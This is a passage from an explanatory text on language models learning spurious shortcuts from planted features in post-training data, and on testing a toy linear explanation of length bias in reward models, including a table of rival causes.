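The hotel experiment showed that a small language model can learn to rely on spurious details. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of tasks and training methods in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted a shortcut in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. In some datasets, the shortcut was an irrelevant date or a particular word that appeared only in correct answers. In others, the correct answers came from an unusually narrow range, such as the numbers 1 to 5.

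Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters were trained by imitating correct answers, by DPO, and by KTO, a method related to DPO that uses responses individually marked as good or bad. Training across nine datasets produced 162 models.

More contamination often reduced accuracy, but not always. On questions about a document, imitation usually did best, with accuracies of about 40–48% against 30–34% for the two preference methods, DPO and KTO. Accuracy fell sharply when the planted shortcut was to reply that there was no answer. On school mathematics, DPO and KTO did better than imitation at both contamination levels, and accuracy barely changed or rose slightly with more contamination. On instructions with constraints, most models did badly at both levels.

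A linear toy model gives one reason why 10% and 90% might differ so little. The percentages are shares of examples, not correlations, and in every affected pair the date or word goes with the better answer. If the other pairs never differed in that feature, its best-fitting weight would be infinite at both 10% and 90%, and would only grow more slowly at 10%. If the feature also occurred at random in the other pairs, the weight would be finite and much larger at 90%. Words such as "the" and "in" surely occur in the other pairs, so the linear model predicts a clear difference for them.

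Accuracy may also fail to reveal that difference. A model that adds "1947" to a correct answer has learned the shortcut, but a judge might still mark the answer correct. Shuieh and colleagues measured the answers that trained models wrote, not how the implicit reward ranked pairs with and without the date. Their results can help researchers choose a training method, but they neither confirm nor refute the toy model's prediction about weights.

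### Testing a toy explanation of length bias

Before applying a toy result to a real reward model, one should ask whether its assumptions can be measured in the real data, whether changing the supposed cause changes the outcome as predicted, and whether other explanations have been ruled out. Razin and colleagues come closest to doing all three. Their theory requires representations that separate good from bad paraphrases, and they measured this separation directly. It had the predicted sign for every paraphrased example in instruction-trained models and for about 97% in the others. They then changed the wording and tested several rival explanations.

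Length bias is a harder case. A reward model has this bias if it scores a longer response higher than an equally good shorter one. The toy explanation is that length correlates with quality in the training data, so the model learns to use length as a proxy for quality that its other features don't capture.

Length is easier to measure than quality. Suppose raters care only about quality, which has a correlation of 0.8 with length, and an analyst's quality score has a correlation of 0.89 with true quality. With the numbers from the earlier two-feature example, a fit to the labels gives the quality score a weight of 0.066 and length a weight of 0.033. The analyst could easily conclude that raters like length, although length gets its weight only because the quality score is imperfect. A better check is to have an editor lengthen or shorten an answer without changing its quality, then ask raters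 to choose between the versions.

If the reward model's own features are equally imperfect, the toy model predicts that lowering the correlation between length and quality from 0.8 to 0.4 will reduce the weight on length from 0.033 to 0.009. At a correlation of zero, the weight should also be zero. A developer can test this by training on pairs selected to lower the correlation, then measuring how much extra reward the model gives to the lengthened answers. If that amount hardly changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

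There are at least three other possible causes. Raters may prefer longer responses, or the base model may have passed on a preference for them. With DPO, the way the reward is calculated may also contribute, because, as Im and Li note, the implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens. With β at 0.1 and an average gain of 0.05 in log probability per token, a 100-token response scores 0.5 and a 300-token response scores 1.5. If the average were negative, longer responses would score lower.

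| Possible cause | Raters shown equally good answers | Effect of a weaker link between length and quality | Another change that should reduce the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length is evidence of unseen quality | No preference | Bias shrinks | Features that capture quality better |
| Raters like length | Prefer the longer | Little change | Different raters |
| Inherited from the base model | No preference | Little change | A different base model |
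| DPO sums over tokens | No preference | Little change | An explicit reward model on the same data |

Training on ties between equally good answers of different lengths should reduce the bias in every row, so its success wouldn't identify the cause. The language-model experiments used hotel details, emojis, dates and particular words as planted features. They show that a model can learn this kind of shortcut, but not how much of a real reward model's length bias comes from it. Several causes may act together, so an experiment on length should report how much each change reduces the extra reward for longer answers.
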